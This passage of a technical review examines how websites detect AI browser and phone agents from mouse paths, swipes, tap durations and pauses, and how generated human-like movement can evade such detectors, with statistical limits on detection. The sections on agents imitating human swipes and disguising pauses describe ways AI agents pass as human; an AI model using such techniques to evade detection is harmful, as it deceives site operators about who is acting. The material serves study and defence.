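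Kang and colleagues describe this as actual mouse movement from one click to the next. However, the distance alone does not show whether these agents moved the pointer through the points in between, because a jump between buttons 150 pixels apart adds as much to the total as a smooth path.

In Kang and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents also typed text one key at a time, whereas in Wang and colleagues' recordings ChatGPT Agent pasted it. The two studies tested different versions and in some cases different products. For example, Kang and colleagues used Anthropic's general computer-use system, not the Claude for Chrome extension. An agent's brand name therefore doesn't reliably predict the input it will produce, and a detector may need retraining after the agent is updated.

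Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, also found short, direct movements. It reports that in a typical agent session, the pointer appears at one point, moves to another and clicks. The mouse is often inactive for two to three seconds between these actions while the model generates the next one.

Such a record contains too few points for many of the usual features. Akamai therefore compared mouse events to words, which reveal little about their author individually but more in combination. It trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to learn how the events in a short sequence relate. A single click after a direct movement is ordinary for a person, but five such clicks, each after more than two seconds of complete stillness, are less ordinary.

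Akamai also examined the people its model wrongly flagged. They tended to be visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Their records were sparse and direct because they had found what they wanted. Akamai expects that giving the model more timing information would correct many of these errors. That may help with visits of several clicks, but a visit with a single click has few intervals to measure.

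### Telling one agent from another

A site may want to admit one agent and block another, so several studies tried to identify which agent was visiting. Kang and colleagues' classifier used behaviour alone to separate all six agents from each other and from 30 people without a mistake. Features of the network connection were much less reliable. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents sent nearly identical traffic, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini's from the encrypted connection's settings alone or the request headers alone.

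The perfect result probably depends heavily on the design of the test pages. Four of the agents skipped the last of the five scenarios in every trial, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared when the pointer hovered over a panel. The classifier's 108 behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened and which actions had succeeded, so it could identify some agents by what they did or failed to do, without using data on how they moved. A site without such pages would not provide these clues.

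The language model behind an agent can also leave traces. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and look for products on Amazon. All the models used the same control software and operated the browser through Playwright, so software differences could not distinguish them. The researchers used a classifier to try to identify each model from the sequence and timing of its clicks, scrolls and keystrokes.

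F1 scores varied considerably between models, from 0.45 for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one set of shopping tasks to 0.96 for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. Even the lowest score was well above the roughly 0.07 expected from guessing.

Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how much the intervals between actions varied and how long the model took to begin. These intervals include the time a model takes to produce its next instruction, which depends on the computers running it as well as on the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues inserted random delays, the classifier did much worse, but it largely recovered after they retrained it on delayed recordings. It then relied more on what the models did, such as which keys they pressed and where they clicked.

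A classifier trained on recordings from one piece of control software performed close to chance when the same models ran in another. Training on recordings from both raised the F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier therefore recognises a combination of model and software, and a site would need examples of each combination to identify it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could detect models absent from its training data. It usually did better than guessing, but for Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, it did worse than guessing on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers assume that the site already knows the visitor is an agent, and they include no human sessions, so their scores do not measure how well a site can tell agents from people.

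Identifying the model also puts the agent's user at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious site could then choose an attack that works on that model.

### Tests of commercial detectors

Wang and colleagues also put Cloudflare's free bot protection on their test site and turned on its options for blocking AI bots. It fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity, but this did not stop their agents.

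The researchers' own classifier detected all seven agents, but the comparison favours it because they had trained it on the same agents doing the same tasks on the same site. Cloudflare's free service had no such training and has to avoid blocking people on many different websites. The test also predates Precursor, which can re-check a passed challenge as a visitor's behaviour changes, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). The free service's results therefore don't measure how well Precursor detects these agents.

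Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* makes a broader comparison, covering five detectors that work in the background: Google's reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Cloudflare Turnstile and Proof of Human, which Roundtable sells. It reports significant differences in how well they detect current bots and agents. Roundtable chose the agents and the test conditions, so it could have favoured its own product, even unintentionally.

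Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* also reports that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent. That result applies to one agent at one point in time, and both agents and detectors have changed since.

None of these tests isolates the effect of movement. By Roundtable's account, Google claims that reCAPTCHA analyses browsing history as well as mouse movements and typing. The open-source version of FingerprintJS, which Wang and colleagues used for their browser fingerprints, collects browser characteristics, not hand movements. If one product catches an agent that another misses, the reason could be an unusual browser setting, a data-centre address or a list of known agents. To measure the contribution of movement, a tester would have to change only the pointer events.

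### Missing movement and the motor models

The academic studies come closer to isolating movement, but their success is little evidence about Fitts's law or minimum jerk as tests. Neither model applies to a jump click, which has no movement time or speed curve. The time between an agent's clicks is mostly the language model's response time, so a site that treated a 2.5-second gap as movement time would be applying Fitts's law to a delay that mostly isn't movement.

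None of Wang and colleagues' 50 features compares movement time with the distance and width of a target, or peak speed with average speed. Their mouse features mainly describe the angles, curvature and direction of a path. The range of those angles was the second most important feature in the combined classifier, after the presence of a paste event. But calculating an angle requires at least three points, and the agents supplied one per click. The classifier probably recognised them by the placeholder value for missing movement, without any comparison of the curvature of their paths with that of a person's.

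In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, features describing the path's shape were among the first the researchers could discard. Removing the measures of the path's efficiency and the variety of its directions did not reduce the detection of agents. These agents were so easy to recognise by other means that the path's shape was not needed, though the shape of human movement may still be informative.

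A real test of the motor models would need agents that produce complete paths to the same targets as people, with the same equipment and logger. If an agent's software added human-like movement, the evidence that identified agents in these studies could disappear, and a detector would have to analyze the path itself.

Missing movement is also weaker evidence than the near-perfect scores suggest, because some people produce jump clicks too, for example with certain assistive tools. The human samples contained few such cases, if any. Kang and colleagues recorded all 30 participants on one of the researchers' laptops, and the CAPTCHA recordings contain only mouse movements. Touchscreen taps usually lack a path too, so a site that flagged every click without a path would flag nearly everyone on a phone.

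## How well generative models imitate human movement

Most current agents lack pointer movement, but software could generate it. Researchers have generated human-like movement for years, mostly for purposes other than deceiving websites, and several recent studies measure how closely it matches recordings of people.

### From describing a movement to generating one

A model of human movement usually has a few adjustable values. A researcher can describe a recording by finding the values that fit it best, or generate a movement by choosing the values and calculating the result. For a button with an index of difficulty of 4 bits, Fitts's law might give a movement time of 0.7 seconds, and the minimum-jerk formula then gives the cursor's position at every moment during that time.

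*Intermittent control as a model of mouse movements* (2021) tests a model that corrects the cursor's course at separate moments instead of continuously. The researchers fitted the model to existing recordings of people using a mouse, then ran the same model to see whether it reproduced the speed curves and the differences between participants. They report a better match than in earlier publications.

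A model with fixed parameters and no randomness produces the same movement every time, whereas people never move in quite the same way twice. A probability distribution can represent this variation by giving the likelihood of every possible movement between a starting point and a target. A detector can use the distribution to measure how unusual a visitor's movement is, and a generator can draw new movements from it. The more accurately the distribution describes people, the harder it is to tell the generated movements from real ones.

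### Simulated users

Interface designers want to know how long a task takes, how tiring it is and how often people will miss a button. Testing every draft with real people is slow, so some researchers use simulated users, the most detailed of which have an arm with muscles. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) explains that older biomechanical models calculated muscle forces from a recorded movement, so they could not predict how anyone would use a new design. A forward model calculates the movement from muscle commands. Researchers usually use reinforcement learning to train a program to choose those commands. The program tries out actions and gradually favours the ones that earn a higher score.

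*Breathing Life Into Biomechanical User Models* (Ikkala et al., 2022) presents User-in-the-Box, a user model that has an arm with 26 muscles and finds its targets through a simulated camera. In the pointing task, the model had to move its fingertip into a sphere between 10 and 30 centimetres wide and keep it there for half a second. It earned 8 points for a hit and lost points for muscular effort and for time spent outside the target, losing more the farther away its fingertip was. The scoring rules did not include Fitts's law or a bell-shaped speed curve.

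After training, the simulated user hit 1,395 of 1,400 targets. Ikkala and colleagues sorted these movements into 25 groups by target distance and width. The average times followed Fitts's law with a slope of 0.12 seconds per bit, and difficulty accounted for 95% of the variance between groups. In a second test, the main stroke closely resembled a minimum-jerk movement. These regularities probably emerged because the simulated user faced the same trade-off as a person. Moving faster improved its score, but a small target left less room for error.

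Harris and Wolpert explained the trade-off between speed and accuracy by noise that grows with the strength of the muscle commands. The simulated arm in *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity* (2020) included this noise and Ikkala and colleagues' arm did not, but both followed Fitts's law. Agreement with the law is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

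The 95% figure also makes the simulation look better than it is. It describes group averages, and averaging made everyday human pointing look just as regular even though single movements varied widely. The targets were also easy. Based on the task's dimensions, the hardest had an index of difficulty of about 3 bits, compared with 4 bits for a 32-pixel button 480 pixels away.

The simulated user differed from people in other ways. Its joints moved in patterns similar to those of one participant from an earlier study, but through different ranges, and it was slightly faster. In another task, a screen showed which of four coloured buttons to press. The simulated user took 3.9 seconds on average to make ten presses, which Ikkala and colleagues think is faster than an average person would manage. It could see the screen and all the buttons at once, while a person would have to look back and forth.

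User-in-the-Box originally took one to two days to train. On newer hardware it took 6.9 hours. Bhattarai and colleagues cut this to about ten minutes for a similar pointing task, or 36 minutes with a more general setup. Some of the speedup probably comes from giving the simulated user the target's position directly instead of having it use a camera. In a workshop, 12 interface researchers, most of them new to reinforcement learning, each trained a simulated user within an hour.

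The faster version also followed Fitts's law, with difficulty accounting for 89% of the variance in average times. Its speed curve had a second, smaller peak from a correction near the target. None of the six models that Fischer and colleagues tested on mouse data in 2021 clearly produced such a correction.

In *Log2Motion*, Miazga, Bussmann and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated arm and hand to a working copy of the Android phone system. Their program reads a log of taps and swipes and generates arm and finger movements that could have produced it. The simulated muscles are noisy, so repeated runs differ slightly and show how often a person might miss. Miazga and colleagues compared the generated movements with motion-capture recordings and report that they fall well within the range of differences between people. But many different movements could produce the same log, so the generated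 movement may not be the one that took place.

A model can produce believable cursor paths without simulating muscles. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) simulates only a simple moving cursor and a controller that chooses actions by predicting what it will observe next. The controller also plans the click and accounts for delays in perception. The simulated paths look plausible for targets of various sizes and vary more than those of comparable methods, but the researchers found the model difficult to set up because it has so many parameters.

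How realistic a simulated user must be depends on its purpose. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025) emphasise that these simulations must reliably reproduce the behaviour that matters for the task. A designer comparing two keyboard layouts may need only realistic movement times. A generator built to evade a detector must also reproduce everything else the detector measures.

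### Synthetic movements as training data

Researchers also use generated movements to train other software. Bhattarai and colleagues describe a program that infers which target a person is heading for. Its developers trained it entirely on simulated movements, and it matched the state of the art.

Synthetic strokes can also enlarge the training set of a biometric system, since few people would provide hundreds of strokes when they open an account. If a person signs a touchscreen ten times, a generator can produce many plausible variants, which help the system learn to tolerate small differences. But the variants contain no new information about the person. If the person signed at a desk all ten times, the variants will not show how they sign on a moving train. Too much artificial variation could also make the system accept other people's signatures.

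Generative models can also provide examples of attacks. The BeCAPTCHA-Mouse detector was trained partly on artificial movements for this reason, and *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar work that makes touchscreen authentication harder to fool.

### What a learned generator picks up

Learned generators use neural networks to find patterns in recordings of human movement, whereas motor models start from a theory of how the hand moves. Adversarial, diffusion and sequence models learn these patterns in different ways.

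In an adversarial model, such as the one BeCAPTCHA-Mouse used, one network generates movements, another judges them, and the two improve in turn. The generator learns to remove the differences from human movement that the other network detects, but any it misses can remain. The generator may also produce only a few convincing kinds of movement, so that each movement might look human but a hundred together would look too similar.

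Developers build a diffusion model by adding random noise to recorded movement paths, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable is left, and training a network to reverse the process. The network can then turn pure noise into a new path, step by step. It adjusts the whole path at once, so it can learn how the beginning of a movement relates to the end.

A sequence model predicts each small step of the cursor from the steps before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The probability of a whole path with steps x₁ to xₙ is:

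p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This equation is exact, so a sequence model can in principle learn any relationship between the steps, but small errors can build up along the path.

All three types of generator learn the characteristics of the people and devices recorded, such as young adults and office mice, along with how hands move. They cannot learn relationships that the recordings leave out. For example, recordings of separate point-to-point movements don't show how long people read a page before they reach for the next button.

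In *DMTG*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers in offline tests were on average 4.75% to 9.73% less accurate on a diffusion model's movements than on those of other generators. Ten classifiers in one set of tests were still right between 87% and 92% of the time. These results concern only the path, so a site might still detect an agent through its automation interface, as happened with replayed human paths.

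### Phone agents that imitate human swipes

Zhu and colleagues measured, feature by feature, how well phone agents imitate people. The researchers want agents to be able to pass as human because, they argue, platforms often block assistants that people have chosen to use. They recorded people and five agent systems in 21 apps, all on the same model of phone, and calculated 24 features of each swipe's shape, speed, acceleration, position and duration. They measured how accurately a detector could separate people from agents using a single feature or all 24; guessing would score about 0.5.

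The unmodified agents swiped in almost perfectly straight lines. For the social media apps, the largest deviation from a straight line was enough to classify 99.7% of swipes correctly. XGBoost, using all 24 features, scored at least 0.995 in each of the five groups of apps. The table compares these agents with agents that imitated human swipes while they worked on social media tasks:

| What the detector used | Unmodified agents | Agents imitating people |
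|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from a straight line | 0.997 | 0.55 |
| Path efficiency | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Duration of the swipe | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Acceleration, 20th percentile | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Acceleration, median | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Height on the screen where the swipe ended | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| All 24 features, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.98 |

After imitation, the shape of the path alone barely distinguished generated movement from human movement. One measure of acceleration remained about as useful for telling them apart, and another became more useful. The XGBoost classifier remained accurate in all five groups of apps, scoring at least 0.945 against every version of the imitation. A support vector machine, a simpler classifier, dropped to 0.875 in one case.

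Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents can imitate people well without becoming worse at their tasks. Their results support this for the shape of the movement path, but an XGBoost classifier still identifies the agents at least 94% of the time, so they do not pass as human.

The exact scores may not carry over to other people or newer agents. Young men made about 65% of the human swipes and elderly people only 5%. More varied human behaviour could overlap more with the agents' behaviour and lower the scores. One of the agent systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024.

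### Matching features one by one and all together

A classifier can be nearly perfect even if most of its features are almost useless individually, because human features are related to each other. Suppose half of people's swipes are short and quick, and the other half are long and slow. A program imitates them by making half its swipes short and half its swipes quick, but chooses length and speed independently:

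| Kind of swipe | People | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Short and quick | 50% | 25% |
| Short and slow | 0% | 25% |
| Long and quick | 0% | 25% |
| Long and slow | 50% | 25% |

A detector that measures only length or only speed does no better than chance, because half the swipes in each group are short and half are quick. A detector that measures both can flag every swipe that is short and slow or long and quick. This classifies all the human swipes and half the imitations correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. With five independent mismatched pairs of features like this one, only one imitation in 32 would avoid every impossible combination, and accuracy would rise to about 98%.

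A marginal distribution is the distribution of a single quantity, and a joint distribution is the distribution of several quantities together. The program in the example matches both marginal distributions perfectly but gets the joint distribution wrong.

A classifier can also combine small differences in several features into a more reliable verdict, even when the relationships between those features are realistic. Both effects probably contributed to XGBoost's high scores, along with the few features that individually still distinguished imitated movement from human movement.

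Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of features and found that five to ten were enough to identify unmodified agents almost perfectly. When the agents imitated human movement, the support vector machine generally scored between 0.85 and 0.95, even with all 24 features. They also prove that one form of imitation would reduce a broad class of detectors to guessing in the ideal limit of unlimited human recordings, but the detectors in their experiments did far better than guessing.

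Many regularities of human movement are relationships between variables. Fitts's law relates movement time to target distance and width, the two-thirds power law relates speed to curvature, and the scatter of a stroke's end points grows with its speed. A generator could match people's average speed, curvature and scatter and still get all three relationships wrong. Motor theory therefore helps in designing detectors, because it indicates which combinations of variables to check. It is just as useful in designing generators, which can build in some of these relationships without copying anyone's recordings.

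### Landing points and pauses

The shape of a path and the length of a tap are easy to imitate because they rarely affect the outcome. People mostly held a tap for 0.05 to 0.10 seconds, while unmodified agents released it almost instantly, so a simple rule based on tap length distinguished the two with at least 98% accuracy. Imitation reduced that accuracy to 61–63%.

The landing point is harder to imitate because it can determine whether an action succeeds. Zhu and colleagues explain that agents aim for the centre of a button, while people's touches scatter around the centre. An agent that scattered its touches without knowing the button's exact edges would sometimes miss. The right amount of scatter also depends on the button's size, since people can be less precise with a large button than with a small one.

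The measurements only partly support this explanation. With imitation, the accuracy of a swipe's end height as a signal rose only from 0.62 to 0.73, so it was never strong evidence by itself. A swipe's end point also depends on the app and the task, and it is not the same as the spot where a finger taps a button.

Pauses between actions were the hardest to imitate. People usually acted again quickly, with an occasional long wait. One agent typically took 5 to 10 seconds between actions and another 50 to 80 seconds, because their language models needed time to choose the next step. A rule based only on these intervals was right 80% to 92% of the time. Zhu and colleagues managed to disguise the pauses well enough to reduce this to between 50% and 60%, but the agents then completed fewer tasks:

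| Apps | Unmodified agents | Imitated swipes and taps | Imitated swipes and taps, disguised pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 48% | 56% | 45% |
| Shopping | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| Video streaming | 61% | 84% | 75% |
| Trip planning | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Office and learning | 58% | 52% | 29% |

The disguise sometimes changed what was on the screen without the agent's knowledge, so the agent's next planned action no longer made sense. Trip planning suffered most, with success falling from 75% to 15%. The success rates are somewhat erratic, as the improvement in video streaming shows, but disguising the pauses lowered success in every group compared with imitating only swipes and taps. The disguise was also repetitive, which made the agents' movement easier to recognise. In the social media apps, XGBoost's accuracy rose from 0.977 to 0.999.

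Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that released detectors classified learned movement as human, but that the timing between actions still differed from people's.

Faster language models will shorten these pauses but won't necessarily make them more human. People wait longer when there is more to read, and Chapuis and colleagues found that they hesitate before clicking a button that closes a window. To imitate this, an agent would have to produce the right pause for each page and decision. Matching the overall distribution of human pauses would not be enough, for the same reason that matching swipe length and speed separately is not.

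Zhu and colleagues expect future detectors to look beyond individual movements for signs of curiosity, distraction and indecision. These signs might be harder to imitate, but many human visits, including the quick one-link visits that Akamai's model misjudged, contain few of them.

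## How much a movement record can prove statistically

Every measurement of imitation depends on the detector as well as the movement, so a better detector might catch an imitation that another missed. Probability theory can set limits that hold for every possible detector.

### The best possible detector

Suppose a site knew how often every possible movement record occurs among people and how often it occurs among agents. Call these two distributions P and Q. A detector receives one record and has to decide which distribution it came from, so any yes-or-no detector amounts to a list A of the records that it flags. Its detection rate is Q(A), the probability that an agent's record is on the list, and its false positive rate is P(A). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of agents and the share of people that it classifies correctly:

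balanced accuracy = ½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ [1 + Q(A) − P(A)]

The best detector flags every record that is more common among agents than among people, because each one adds more to Q(A) than to P(A). This produces the largest possible gap between Q(A) and P(A), which is called the total variation distance, or TV. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no record could come from both.

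In the invented swipe example, half of the imitation's swipes use the two combinations that people never produce, so TV is 0.5 and the best possible balanced accuracy is 75%. The simple detector already reached 75%, so a more sophisticated one could not do better. Rounding or discarding data never increases TV and often reduces it.

As imitation becomes exact, TV falls to zero and the best balanced accuracy falls to one half. A program can already reach this limit for single movements by replaying the recorded movement of a randomly chosen person on the same task. The replayed movement comes from P itself, so its shape and timing cannot distinguish the program from a person.

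A detector's measured accuracy puts a lower limit on TV, because TV determines the highest accuracy any detector can reach. XGBoost correctly classified at least 94.5% of swipes against every form of imitation that Zhu and colleagues tried. If people and agents counted equally in that score, TV was at least 0.89. When a detector does no better than guessing, TV may be small, or the detector may be poor.

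### The same argument about machine-written text

The same argument appeared earlier in the debate about detecting text written by language models. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to limit the AUC of any detector. At every threshold, the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives:

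AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Best balanced accuracy | AUC, at most | Detection rate at 1% false positives, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to a site that wants to avoid blocking people. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts with 1% false positives only if the TV between the two distributions is at least 0.89, which means they hardly overlap.

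Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with another measure of distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS). In their analysis, a detector gives each record a probability D of being human. Its score is the average of log D over people plus the average of log(1 − D) over agents. For any fixed agent, the best possible score is:

−log 4 + 2 × JS

If the distributions are identical, JS is zero, and the best detector assigns a probability of 50% to every record and scores −log 4, or about −1.39. If the distributions do not overlap, JS is log 2 and the best score is 0, which requires being certain and right about every record. JS divided by log 2 is the average number of bits a record provides about its source when people and agents are equally common. In the swipe example, this is 0.31 bits. JS and TV are both zero exactly when the distributions are identical, so switching measures does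 not avoid the limit.

Both arguments apply only if the imitation is close. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as language models improve, and they tested this by estimating TV for four sizes of GPT-2. Counting every possible passage was impractical, so they sorted words and word fragments into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. The estimates fell as the models grew. But the grouping discards information, so the true TV could be much higher and might not fall in the same way. Estimating TV for cursor movements presents the same difficulty, since even a 0.6-second movement has 74 recorded coordinates.

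### Adding up evidence

A site often records more than one movement. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point in reply to the argument about text. In its example, an investigator checking whether a social media account belongs to a bot may learn little from one post but can collect hundreds.

If P and Q differ at all, the total variation distance between the distributions of n independent samples from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUC grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between P and Q for a single sample, so halving TV can require four times as many samples. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, presents this result alongside the limit on what a single sample can show. The two are compatible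 because that limit doesn't apply to many samples taken together.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores were normally distributed and the passages independent, a second passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81. How the researchers built the pairs may explain part of the difference.

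If a detector has an AUC of 0.72 on a single mouse movement, and its scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation for people and agents, the average agent scores 0.82 standard deviations higher than the average person. To keep false positives at 1%, the site has to set its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. Only about 7% of agents score above that threshold on a single movement.

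Averaging 25 independent scores reduces their random scatter by a factor of five, which increases the separation to 4.1 standard deviations. At the same false positive rate, the detector then catches about 96% of agents. If the movements are independent, a weak detector can therefore become a strong one within a few minutes of browsing.

### Why 25 movements may count as four

The scores of one visitor's movements are often related, which is also why a majority vote can go wrong. Suppose any two scores from the same visitor have a correlation of ρ, for people and agents alike. Then n movements provide as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

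n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 25 movements are worth 25/5.8, or about 4.3. The detection rate falls from 96% to about 27%. However many movements the site collects, they are never worth more than 1/ρ = 5 independent ones. The table gives the share of agents caught with 1% false positives:

| Movements | Independent | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
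| 5 | 31% | 26% | 17% |
| 25 | 96% | 67% | 27% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 85% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% | 31% |

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, assuming that the samples fall into independent groups, as the topics of a long document might be. Dependence within a group raises the number of samples needed. The movements of one visitor may all belong to a single group. The number needed would then grow with the number collected, so collecting more might never be enough.

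Real mouse data show both patterns. Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond (2018), in *Intrusion Detection Using Mouse Dynamics*, studied recordings of ten people working over remote desktop connections. Their task was to recognise a particular user, not an agent, but the scores add up in the same way. They gave each mouse action a probability of belonging to the account holder and averaged these over several actions. They tested the method first on actions from the same sessions as the training data, and then on separate sessions:

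| Actions averaged | AUC, same sessions | AUC, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The first column of results is close to what independent scores would produce. In the second, 20 independent actions would have raised the AUC from 0.79 to more than 0.999, but it reached only 0.90. If the scores are normally distributed, the 20 actions were worth about 2.6 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between action scores. This correlation probably didn't show up in the same-session test because the classifier had trained on other actions from those sessions and had already learned their peculiarities. On a real site, each new visit is a separate session.

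The correlation among human movements can also help a detector. A person's movements resemble one another because the same body and mouse produce them. If a program draws each movement independently from recordings of the whole population, 25 movements may look like the work of 25 people. A detector that averages the scores would miss this, but one that compares the movements with each other could find it. The 27% limit therefore applies when people and agents are equally consistent, not to every detector given 25 movements.

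### What the calculation assumes

Besides independence, the 96% figure assumes that the detector was trained on the right generator, that the human data are stable, and that the agent does not adapt.

The best detector compares how likely a record is under P and under Q, so building it requires both distributions. A site can collect human records, but it has agent records only from programs it already knows about. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their classifier to identify unseen agents as separate classes. The choice of training data can matter more than the number of movements. Nilforushan and colleagues tested detection of mouse movements from a learned generator, using recordings of three people. The AUC was 0.72 when the detector was trained on the same generator, 0.49 when it was trained on older imitators, and 0.51 to 0.52 when it was trained only on human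 data.

Collecting more movements does not fix a detector that measures the wrong thing. If the detector only averages normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUC of exactly 0.5 for a single movement stays at 0.5 however many are added. With a single-movement AUC of 0.52, a site would need about 3,400 independent movements to match the performance of 25 movements at an AUC of 0.72. If a new agent scores slightly more human than people do, each extra movement makes the detector more likely to rate the agent as more human than a real person.

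Combining many movements also magnifies errors in the human data. Suppose a site uses office workers to set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but its visitors score 0.2 standard deviations closer to the agents than those workers do. With one movement, the false positive rate rises to 1.7%, which the site might not notice. With 25 independent movements, the shift is five times as large relative to the remaining scatter, and the rate is about 9%. With 100 movements, it is 37%. Wang and colleagues caution that their data do not capture the full diversity of human behaviour.

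Zhu and colleagues' formula and Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem both treat the agent's distribution as fixed, but developers update their agents, sometimes because the agents have been blocked. The site then needs reliable examples of the new behaviour to retrain its detector, and it most needs examples from the agents it failed to recognise.

### Scoring distance from human data alone

One response to unknown generators is to train a detector only on human movement and flag whatever lies too far from it. Human hands change much more slowly than software, so the detector should not become outdated each time a new agent appears.

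This approach can fail because an agent's movements do not have to be unusual. Suppose a measurement of people's movements follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a program produces the same average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The program's movements tend to be more typical than a person's, so a detector that flags the most unusual 1% of human movements would flag almost none of the program's.

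The program can be detected because its movements vary too little. If a site measures the spread of 25 independent movements and sets its threshold to flag the 1% of people who vary least, it catches about 99% of the program's visits. This test also uses only human data. A detector of this kind therefore needs to check whether a visitor's movements are too uniform, as well as whether any single movement is too unusual.

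A test based on movement records can miss generators that match people in everything it measures, and it tends to flag people who move unusually. Motor models can make the test safer by distinguishing movements that are rare in people from those that are impossible for them. For example, a slow, winding path to a button is uncommon but humanly possible, while a throughput of 200 bits per second is far outside human ability, regardless of which agents existed when the site chose its threshold.

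A test built from human data alone cannot catch every agent. If a test passes 99% of people, a program that reproduces the human distribution also passes it 99% of the time. A detector trained on examples of agents can look for the particular ways those agents differ from people.

### How common agents are

The share of flagged sessions that come from agents depends on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that come from agents, as well as on the detection rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a site has a million sessions, 2% of them from agents, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agent sessions and 9,800 of the 980,000 human sessions, so about a third of the flagged sessions are human.

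| Share of agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flagged visitors who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 30% | 285,000 | 7,000 | 98% |

With 30% agents, the same detector's flags are almost always right, so two sites could buy the same product and get very different results. The base rate can also differ within one site, for example between a price list that agents read constantly and a page for cancelling an account. If the detector caught only 27% of agents, as in the example with correlated movements, the site with 2% agents would flag 5,400 agents and 9,800 people.

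The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring the base rate. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusion detection, arguing that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the fallacy persists in the field and that researchers should study false positives as closely as successful detections.

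For 99% of the visitors it flags to be agents, the site with 2% agents would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%, or one person in 5,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a researcher would need about 15,000 independent human sessions, even if none of them were wrongly flagged. Wang and colleagues' test set contained only about 109 such sessions.

### Failing a test and passing one

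The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which compares how often the evidence occurs under each explanation. In the example above, a flag is 95 times as likely for an agent as for a person (95% against 1%). A site can multiply this ratio by the odds that a visitor is an agent before the test to get the odds after a flag. If 2% of visitors are agents, the odds rise from 1 to 49 before the flag to 95 to 49 after it, which is the same 66% probability as before.

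Some failures are much stronger evidence than a typical flag. By the earlier rough estimate, only about 3 in a million long human movements would stay within half a pixel of a minimum-jerk curve by chance. If one agent in ten produced such curves, the likelihood ratio would be about 33,000. Even on a site where only one session in a thousand comes from an agent, a visitor who made such a movement would have about a 97% chance of being an agent.

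That calculation leaves out people whose software smooths their cursor movements. If one person in 10,000 used software that produced the same curve, the probability that the user is an AI agent would fall to about 50%. The most common innocent explanation therefore limits how strongly a failed test can point to an AI agent, however unlikely the movement would be for an unaided hand. A failed test is still strong evidence that software shaped the movement, but not necessarily that the software was an AI agent.

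Passing is a different kind of evidence, because it depends on how many agents imitate people well. Suppose that 99% of people pass a test, that good imitators also pass 99% of the time, and that all other agents fail:

| Good imitators among agents | Failing: how much likelier for an agent than a person | Passing: how much likelier for a person than an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 100 times |
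| 10% | 90 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 51 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.1 times |
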